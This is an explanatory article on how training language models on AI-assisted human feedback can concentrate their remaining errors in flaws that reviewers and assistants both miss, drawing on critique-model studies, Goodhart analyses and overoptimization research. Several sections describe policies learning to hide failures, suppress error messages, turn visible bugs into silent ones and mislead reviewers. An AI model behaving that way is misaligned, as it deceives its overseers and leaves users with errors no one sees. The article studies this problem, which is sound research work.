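# How training on AI-assisted human feedback can concentrate a model's errors where reviewers do not see them

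## How assisted human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on it because a good answer is often hard to define but fairly easy to recognize. Christiano and colleagues popularized its present form in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, observed that it had become the main way to prepare language models for release.

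Training on human feedback needs reviewers who can tell good work from bad. That gets harder as models write longer programs and more technical answers, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both tried giving the reviewer an AI system that points out possible flaws. Fewer flaws should then get through, but training still rewards the model for accepted work with flaws that both the reviewer and the AI system missed. The worry is that the trained model's remaining errors will be concentrated in work that looks fine to both.

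### One training cycle

In each training cycle, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt, such as a request for a short Python function, and writes an answer. A review assistant, an AI system that helps a person judge the answer, reads the prompt and the answer and lists possible flaws, such as the function failing on an empty list. The human reviewer reads the answer and the list, checks whatever seems worth checking, and gives a verdict. The verdict can be a score, though developers often ask for a choice between two answers. The reviewer and the assistant together form the review team, and their verdict is the training signal.

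Training consumes far more verdicts than people can supply. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model, a second neural network that learns from the collected examples to predict what the reviewers would decide. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, the algorithm looks for the parameters θ that maximize

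E[ r̂(x) + λ(x) ], averaged over outputs x that the policy with parameters θ writes,

where r̂(x) is the reward model's score and λ(x) is a regularizer, typically a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The true quality of x appears nowhere in the expression. It enters only through the verdicts that the reward model learned from. Developers then repeat the cycle with fresh verdicts on the updated policy's answers.

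Several methods change one part of this cycle. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human's comparison of two answers with an AI model's. This makes labels much cheaper and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, brings the AI model's own biases into the training target. An AI model whose verdict is used directly as the reward is called a judge. Preference optimization, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the reward model and the reinforcement learning step. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Developers can also train on these top-scoring answers, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* presents as a simpler step before full reinforcement learning. All of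 these methods favor accepted answers, whether or not they should have been accepted.

### Why developers gave reviewers an assistant

OpenAI explained the motive for assisted feedback in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). People struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. A model trained on their ratings may therefore learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors they systematically overlook.

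The accompanying study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), used an easier task. The researchers trained language models on human-written examples to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. Paid reviewers then looked for flaws in summaries from three sources: the model, a person summarizing honestly, and a person who had planted a hard-to-see flaw. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques.

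Reviewers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, against 54%, and gave an average rating of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6. More criticism is weak evidence of better review, because a reviewer who sees eight complaints may well accept a false one. The planted flaws were a firmer test. Reviewers working alone found the intended flaw 27% of the time, while reviewers with critiques found it 45% of the time and still missed it in the other 55% of cases. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so assisted reviewers found more flaws without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

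Saunders and colleagues also found one reason an assistant leaves flaws unmentioned. On summarization, their models were better at picking out the poorer of two summaries than at writing critiques that justified the choice, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. Some flaws affected the model's scores but never appeared in the critiques that reviewers read.

Two years later OpenAI moved to real programming tasks with CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They were also asked to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers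 trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to tune CriticGPT to score well on it.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been inserted into the code, but 63% of the time when the bugs had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers. They also preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to critiques from people working alone in 60% of comparisons. These percentages measure preferences between critiques, not the share of bugs caught.

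Neither collection is a fair sample of what reviewers overlook. The naturally occurring bugs came from answers in which a human rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so at least one person had noticed each one. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they reflect a contractor's idea of a subtle mistake, which may differ from the mistakes a model makes. The choice of training material also affected the assistant. McAleese and colleagues report that one version of CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

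In a recheck of old training data, CriticGPT reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped that far only 6% of the time. The two percentages do not seem to cover the same set of answers, since the 24% includes only those CriticGPT flagged. Even so, human raters had approved a fair number of flawed answers that an assistant could help find.

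#### Missed bugs and invented bugs

An assistant can fail by missing a real bug or by inventing one. Recall is the share of real bugs that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that point to real bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward-model score for every passage it highlights, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus raises recall but lowers precision.

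A missed bug lets the policy earn reward for a bad answer, while an invented bug can make a good answer lose its reward. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented problem. Nobody knows which balance between missed and invented bugs produces the best policy. Finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each balance tested, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

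Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did alone, but found a similar number of bugs. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. This suggests that the contractors also missed most of the bugs CriticGPT missed, although the study did not measure this directly.

Critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on hard competition problems. The contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the test suite and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. The researchers had needed many samples from the model to find a correct solution to each problem, and they suspected that a critic using far less computation could not judge the solutions well enough to help.

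### Assisted review in 2025 and 2026

Little is public about how much companies use AI assistants to help reviewers train commercial models. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labeling. The collection of preference data remains one of the most opaque parts of training with human feedback, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and as of 2026 no open model comes with a fully open set of human preferences.

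Press reports from September 2026 show that people still do much of this work, and that some of them are not allowed to use AI for it. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that people read users' ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Eight days later, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on training work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, even the people who audit other contractors may not use AI to write feedback, and the ban includes Grammarly and machine translation. One worker said that colleagues break the ban "all the time".

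The rules quoted in these reports concern tools that workers bring themselves. They do not establish whether OpenAI shows its raters critiques that it produces. A contractor who consults a chatbot without disclosing it is still reviewing with AI assistance, but nobody has selected or tested the assistant, and the data does not record its use.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing human raters model-written critiques, and warns that raters may come to defer to those critiques. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a related form of help on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Their assistant searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or not. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters working alone. The researchers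 then accepted the AI rating wherever the AI was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence the assistant had found. Like the OpenAI studies, the experiment did not train a policy on the resulting verdicts.

### The joint blind spot

Some flawed answers pass because neither the assistant nor the reviewer catches the flaw. These answers make up the joint blind spot. The table below sorts 100 flawed answers, each with a single flaw, by whether the assistant flags it and whether the reviewer would notice it unaided. The numbers are invented for illustration.

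| | Human notices | Human does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant flags** | 54 (both catch it) | 16 (caught if the human believes the flag) |
| **Assistant does not flag** | 6 (only the human catches it) | 24 (joint blind spot) |

The assistant misses 30 of the 100 flaws. Of those 30, the human misses 24, or 80%. The joint miss rate is therefore

P(both miss) = P(assistant misses) × P(human misses, given that the assistant missed) = 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

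This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any numbers. The human's overall miss rate, 40% in the table, can be used instead only if the human does as well on the flaws the assistant missed as on all the others. In that case, 12 flaws would escape both. There is reason to doubt this condition holds, because flaws that are hard for the assistant to spot tend to be hard for people too. With overall miss rates of 30% and 40%, both could miss the flaws in anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 100 answers, and testing the assistant and the human separately cannot narrow that range.

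A reviewer may read a correct warning and dismiss it. Such cases are not part of the joint blind spot, but they raise the team's false-acceptance rate, the share of flawed outputs it accepts. An assistant may also change how carefully people look, so what they notice has to be measured with the assistant switched on.

The study by Jain and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the condition matters. Human raters were wrong on 19.4% of all sentences, but on 28.7% of the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. Low confidence is a loose stand-in for a miss, since the AI was still right on 60.5% of those sentences. The human error rates also include accurate sentences that raters wrongly rejected. The higher human error rate on low-confidence sentences is what we would expect if people and AI find the same cases hard, but the overlap was far from complete. Human accuracy fell much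 less than the AI's on those sentences, which is why handing them to people helped at all.

### Why a fixed test is not enough

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to quality once someone optimizes for it. For a policy in training, the measure is the review team's approval. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the real goal. In some cases further optimization merely stops helping, and in others it makes results on the real goal worse.

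A test of a review team normally uses a fixed collection of flawed answers. The resulting miss rate is an average over that collection, so it applies to new answers only if they contain a similar mix of flaws. Training changes the mix because it makes accepted answers more likely, including those with flaws the team missed. The team's miss rate can therefore rise even if its skills stay the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a more severe version, in which optimization pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal were correlated, often with little warning.

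Casper and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping to people who could not judge depth. No AI assistant helped these reviewers. They might have done well on a fixed set of recordings from before training, because few of those attempts would have happened to put the hand in that position.

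OpenAI's two studies were fixed tests in this sense. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether larger models would keep getting better at criticizing their own answers if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques. McAleese and colleagues said it would be more informative to train one policy with assisted reviewers and another with unassisted ones, then compare the code the two policies write. They judged this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own into the labels. No one appears to have published that comparison since, at least not with a count of the flaws that both the reviewers and their assistant missed.

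## How training changes which errors remain

Training's effect on the mix of flaws is easiest to see when the developer repeatedly retrains the policy on only the answers the team accepts.

### A worked example

Suppose 70% of the policy's answers are correct before training. Another 15% have a flaw the human notices, 10% have a flaw that only the assistant flags, and 5% have a flaw that neither catches.

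The team accepts 95% of the correct answers and rejects the rest because of invented bugs and other mistaken objections. It accepts 5% of the answers with a flaw the human notices, and 10% of those with a flaw only the assistant flags, because the human sometimes dismisses a correct warning. Answers in the blind spot look correct to the team, so it also accepts 95% of them. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that each retrained policy reproduces the mix of answers in its training data.

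Out of 100 answers in the first round, the team accepts 73. Of these, 66.5 are correct, 0.75 have a flaw the human notices, 1 has a flaw only the assistant flags, and 4.75 have a blind-spot flaw. The retrained policy therefore starts the second round with blind-spot flaws in 6.5% of its answers (4.75 out of 73).

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
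| Flaw the human notices | 15% | 1.0% | 0.06% |
| Flaw only the assistant flags | 10% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| Flaw in the joint blind spot | 5% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| All flaws | 30% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Blind-spot share of all flaws | 17% | 73% | 97% |
| Answers the team accepts | 73% | 93% | 95% |
| Flawed answers the team accepts | 22% | 72% | 92% |

The team's false-acceptance rate, in the last row, rises from 22% to 92%, although the team treats each type of flaw exactly as it did at the start.

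The 5% of correct answers that the team rejects hardly matter here, because plenty of correct answers remain to learn from. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of models retrained on their own accepted code, found the same asymmetry between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. With the amount of training data fixed, replacing a quarter of the correct programs with copies of other correct programs did no measurable harm, while replacing them with wrongly accepted programs lowered accuracy on new problems by 2.57 percentage points. Wrong rejections did more damage in reinforcement learning, where they push the model away from good answers instead of just withholding examples.

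### Concentration, growth and conversion

Flaws become concentrated in the blind spot as its share of them rises from 17% to 97%. This happens whenever the team rejects visible flaws more often than blind-spot flaws. If the team accepted 80% of answers with blind-spot flaws instead of 95%, two rounds would reduce those answers slightly, to 4.8% of all answers, but they would still make up 96% of the remaining flawed answers.

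Some of the growth in the share of all answers that carry a blind-spot flaw comes from removing the other flaws. The policy starts with one blind-spot answer for every 14 correct ones, and training preserves that ratio because reviewers accept both kinds at the same rate. As visible flaws disappear, the blind-spot share rises from 5% toward a limit of one in 15, or 6.7%.

Growth continues past that point if the team accepts blind-spot answers more often than correct ones. This could happen if correct answers contain awkward caveats and flawed ones read smoothly. If the team accepts 99% of blind-spot answers and 95% of correct ones, the ratio of blind-spot to correct answers rises by about 4.2% each round. The ratio doubles in about 17 rounds, and after about 64 rounds blind-spot answers are as common as correct ones. Accuracy peaks at 92.6% after the second round and then declines, while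 the acceptance rate keeps rising.

In the long run, the type of answer with the highest acceptance rate dominates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that repeated retraining on selected outputs maximizes the expected reward of the selection rule. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people's preferences shift as they see more of the model's output. Under that assumption, repeated selection amplifies an initial advantage until one kind of output dominates, unless the developer mixes in enough reference data from outside the loop.

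Blind-spot flaws can also become more common relative to correct work because they are easier to produce. A retrained policy copies its examples imperfectly and may reproduce a plausible shortcut more reliably than a full solution. A 4% advantage in each round would have the same effect as the 99% acceptance rate above.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a similar condition for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes errs. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model, the share of wrong answers the trained model gives falls toward zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and rises toward one if J is negative. They also trained a small language model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the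 sign of J.

Rad and colleagues do not separate wrong answers by how visible their flaws are, but the worked example suggests a reason to do so. For all flaws together, J starts at 0.73 and falls to 0.03 after two rounds, because the team accepts most of the flaws that remain. For blind-spot flaws alone, J is zero from the start, so the reward does nothing to reduce them.

The remaining effect is conversion, in which the policy learns to turn a visible flaw into one that the team misses. For example, a function that crashes on an empty list might, after training, catch the error and return zero, which is still wrong but no longer causes a crash. If the policy converted a tenth of its visible flaws before the first round, the blind spot would start at 7.5% of answers and reach 9.7% after two rounds.

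Pure selection can only make existing kinds of answers more common. In Rad and colleagues' model, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. A neural network can also produce new kinds of answers, because a reward for hiding errors on one task may make it hide errors on others. To tell conversion from selection, researchers have to check whether the untrained policy already produced the same flawed answers.

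#### What training experiments have found

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two groups of small models on 250 programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other was rewarded for passing roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

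The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on new tasks. An audit of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set found that about 48% were truly wrong. But the rate of these rewarded failures did not grow over 400 training steps or in a continuation twice as long. The untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs, and the programs showed no signs of deliberate cheating. This fits selection among existing errors and does not support conversion. Accuracy on new tasks after training on these weak tests was at most 0.75 points lower, with 95% confidence. The experiment trained a policy but had no human reviewer or assistant, and its models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

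Training may even repair blind-spot flaws that it never targets. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) simulated a simple classifier and a checker that approved every answer in one region of the task. When the classifier trained on corrections to its rejected answers, wrong answers that the checker accepted fell from 33% to 25% of all answers, because better general performance carried over into the unchecked region. When the classifier also trained on its own accepted answers, as in the worked example, they fell only to 30%. The ratio of flawed to correct answers can therefore change even when the checker accepts both at the same rate, contrary to the worked example's assumption.

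Greater ability can also make a model's wrong answers more likely to pass review. Rajput and colleagues also gave language models of different sizes the same school mathematics problems and had a fixed AI checker review the solutions. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The three largest models gave similar results. None of the models had trained against the checker, so the difference comes from their ability, or at least their size. A policy that becomes more capable during training might likewise make mistakes that are harder to catch.

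Consistent with these results, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, reports that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger erode accuracy gradually or stay bounded. The review notes that almost all published error rates come from tests on fixed sets of outputs, and that no one has directly measured how much these tests understate the exploitable errors that appear in reinforcement learning.

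### The general formula

Keeping or discarding whole answers is a crude form of training. In reinforcement learning, the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. With that penalty, the exact solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and r(x, y) is the reward. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

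The number β sets how strongly differences in reward affect the policy. When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting point. As β approaches zero, nearly all probability moves to the highest-scoring answers. Notation differs between papers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.

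For any two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [ π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ] · exp( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / β ).

If a flawed answer and a correct one receive the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however hard the developer optimizes. If the flawed answer receives a slightly higher reward, a small enough β makes it much more likely than the correct one, however rare it was initially.

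The worked example is a special case of the formula. Each round of selection multiplies the share of each type of answer by its acceptance rate, so k rounds correspond to using the logarithm of the acceptance rate as the reward and setting β = 1/k. For two rounds, β = 1/2.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three answers. The starting policy gives two of them probabilities of 49% each and the third 2%. The third is the least acceptable, but it gets the highest reward because the reward also counts a spurious feature. Before training, the reward looks informative because it ranks the two common answers correctly. By the formula, the third answer becomes more likely than the best one once β falls below the difference in their rewards divided by 3.2, the natural logarithm of 49/2. A test on answers from the starting policy would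 include the third answer only about once in 50 samples.

The formula describes a perfect optimizer with a fixed reward. In an actual training run, time is limited and the network cannot adjust every answer separately, so the carryover and conversion described above can occur.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimizing a measure can stop it from tracking the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The categories overlap, but they help to distinguish the effect of optimization on a fixed set of errors from new errors that a policy may create.

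Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for high scores also selects cases where the score is too high. The concentration of errors most closely resembles this form of Goodhart's law. An accepted answer is more likely to be correct than a rejected one, but if it is flawed, the team has misjudged it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

It need not make the policy worse. Suppose the measured reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra unit of measured reward then brings, on average,

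Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(noise) ]

units of true quality, where Var is the variance. With equal variances the policy gains half of what the reward suggests, and more optimization still helps. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang show, that stops being true if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the highest-scoring cases, a better score then goes with a worse result.

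Extremal Goodhart, a more severe form of Goodhart's law described in *Embedded Agency*, occurs when optimization moves outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. Growth in the errors reviewers miss would be an example if training favors answers that were rare when the developer tested the review team. For example, reviewers may have learned that detailed answers are usually better, and then face a model that adds detail to every answer whether or not it helps.

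Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal. Conversion is an example, since a function that catches an error and returns zero gets a better verdict from the team but is still wrong.

Conversion can also be adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with different goals responds to the measure. One example is the cobra effect, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Training on approval creates a similar incentive for the policy, even without a plan to deceive, because ordinary training updates can reinforce whatever earns approval. A policy that could predict its reviewers' mistakes would be a more serious problem, since it could search for blind spots that earlier answers had not reached.

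### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how true quality changes under optimization. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized models from the GPT-3 family against these reward models, and used the gold model to check the results.

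Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model kept rising. The researchers measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fit the gold reward R:

- Best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, and further optimization lowers it. For best-of-N selection the peak is at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gold reward is back where it started. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

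Larger reward models and more preference data led to better gold scores. A larger policy began with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it overoptimized about as much. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed part of the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart and most of the decline through b to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies.

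Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of repeatedly collecting fresh labels. If k rounds of labeling divide the distance d equally, their formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term of b·d·log k. Fresh labels help when the reward model predicts the reviewers' judgments wrongly, but reviewers would still accept answers with the kinds of errors they cannot see. The experiment cannot measure that problem because the gold model's judgments are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues called the lack of a gap between the labels and what people really want the main limitation of their work.

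Later research extended the curves without closing this gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to preference optimization, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. It also found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. This is some evidence that ease of learning affects which errors grow.

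Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Because of the logarithm, additional comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. The 70-billion-parameter model again supplied both the labels and the standard of truth.

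Training can raise the measured reward without improving true quality at any point. In a legal-reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward based on surface features of the answer rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the reward for correct answers stayed around zero throughout. To explain such results in general, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger optimization pushes a policy toward properties that its evaluator cannot detect.

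### Rewarding what the human believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the gap between the labels and the truth, which Gao and colleagues left out. In their model, the human sees only part of what the policy did, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two attempts by how good each probably was.

Let G(s) be the true value of a complete sequence of events s, and let G_obs(s) be the value the human expects it to have, given what they saw. A policy's true performance, J, is the average of G over the sequences it produces, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Suppose the same events always produce the same observations, and the developer treats the comparisons as if the human had seen everything. Then, even with unlimited comparisons, a policy is optimal under the learned reward when it maximizes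 J_obs.

The human can overestimate some sequences and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a policy that is truly optimal:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimate goes up, and so does apparent performance.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimate goes down, but true performance falls as well. The policy spends effort on looking good that it should have spent on the task.

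They prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly optimal, then compared with any truly optimal policy that the learned reward ranks lower, it must show at least one of these failures. The core of the argument is short. For every policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal one, so the left-hand side is larger. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower. A higher overestimate together with the higher J_obs meets one of the two definitions, and a lower underestimate together with the lower J meets the other.

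In one example, a policy installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. The human reads a log with no errors and must guess whether the policy skipped the risky installation or hid its failure. If the human thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favors hiding. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a suspicious human assumes it never happened. Training then favors producing a long log, even though the human would prefer not to read it. In small simulations, the policy changed its behavior where the theory predicted, except in four cases in the second example.

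Understanding what the human saw helps, but may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the policy suppressed error messages, so the human's comparisons can determine only an average value for the two, however many are collected. Lang and colleagues tested a method that was given the simulated human's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck by their account, and failed in the fourth, where the comparisons left the true values ambiguous.

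Their model contains no review assistant. If an assistant always makes the same comments on the same output, those comments can count as part of what the human sees, and the theorem still applies. A good assistant corrects some of the human's beliefs, and training then favors outputs that the human still overestimates even with the assistant's help. The theorem assumes fixed observations, so it does not cover a language model whose comments on the same output vary.

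*RLHS* (2025) argues that human uncertainty in general, including uncertainty about an answer's later consequences, leads to the same kind of failure as missing information. By this argument, the failure can occur even when a reviewer can see every line of a short program. The two problems merge when the work is too long to read in full. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time to read a full record of the agent's actions.

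### Is a lower error rate enough?

In the worked example, training removes more than three quarters of the flaws. For every 15 visible flaws it removes, the policy gives 14 more correct answers and one more answer with a hidden flaw. Someone who uses the answers without reviewing them is therefore better off after training as long as one hidden flaw does less harm than 15 visible ones.

That condition may not hold. A function that crashes the first time someone runs it might waste a few minutes, while one that returns the wrong number without an error could spoil months of analysis. Users may also have been catching many of the visible flaws themselves, in which case training removes errors that did little harm.

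The benefit is smaller for people who receive only work the team has approved. Before training, 8.9% of the accepted answers are flawed. After two rounds, 6.7% are flawed, and nearly all of those flaws are hidden. If the team also prefers blind-spot answers to correct ones, or the policy learns conversion, the error rate can eventually rise again.

Treating acceptance as a measure of accuracy creates a further problem. After two rounds, the team accepts 95% of answers, but about nine in ten of those it rejects are correct. A developer who adjusted for the team's mistakes using the 22% false-acceptance rate from before training would estimate that about 0.2% of answers are flawed, when the true figure is 6.9%. Experiments have measured rises in human false acceptance after training, so using the old rate can also lead developers to underestimate errors in practice.

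Rajput and colleagues observed a similar gap with an AI checker. They repeatedly trained a language model on corrections to its rejected mathematics answers. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the checker, but was between 14% and 32% when measured against the answer key. Training had made the model worse, and no figure based on the checker's verdicts showed this. The result comes from a single training run and demonstrates a failure of monitoring more than a concentration of errors, since the model never improved on the errors the checker could detect.

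## What human reviewers miss after training, and what an assistant changes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a policy's wrong answers before and after the policy was trained for human approval. Their reviewers had no assistant, so the results show what people miss when reviewing alone. Other researchers have studied AI-assisted reviewers but did not train a policy on their verdicts.

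### Training for approval without an assistant

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the first, the policy answered a two-option question about a passage from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argued for its choice. The passages were roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. In the second, the policy wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which compare the program's output with the right output for each input.

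In every case, an automatic reward replaced human judgment during training. One reading policy trained against a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on this kind of answer. Another trained against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how reviewers check code. Because reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one reviewer and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

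After training, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
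|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while correctness barely changed. The false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues computed this rate only on the roughly 100 questions per comparison that the policy got wrong both before and after training. A harder mix of questions therefore cannot explain the rise; the wrong answers had become more convincing. The comparison does not show whether selection or conversion was responsible.

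Error rates rose after the model was trained for 71% of reviewers in the first experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible reviewers did not cause the result. Reviewers did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from the model both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead in a control experiment, correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less. The cause is therefore probably the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

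The kinds of errors changed too. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. Afterward, some passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests. In one example, the reviewer caught a wrong program from before training that passed 58.3% of the problem's full test set, but approved one from after training that passed only 26.8%. Wrong programs after training also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led reviewers to read the code less and test it more. They also contained fewer expressions that crash on unusual inputs, which many reviewers look for first.

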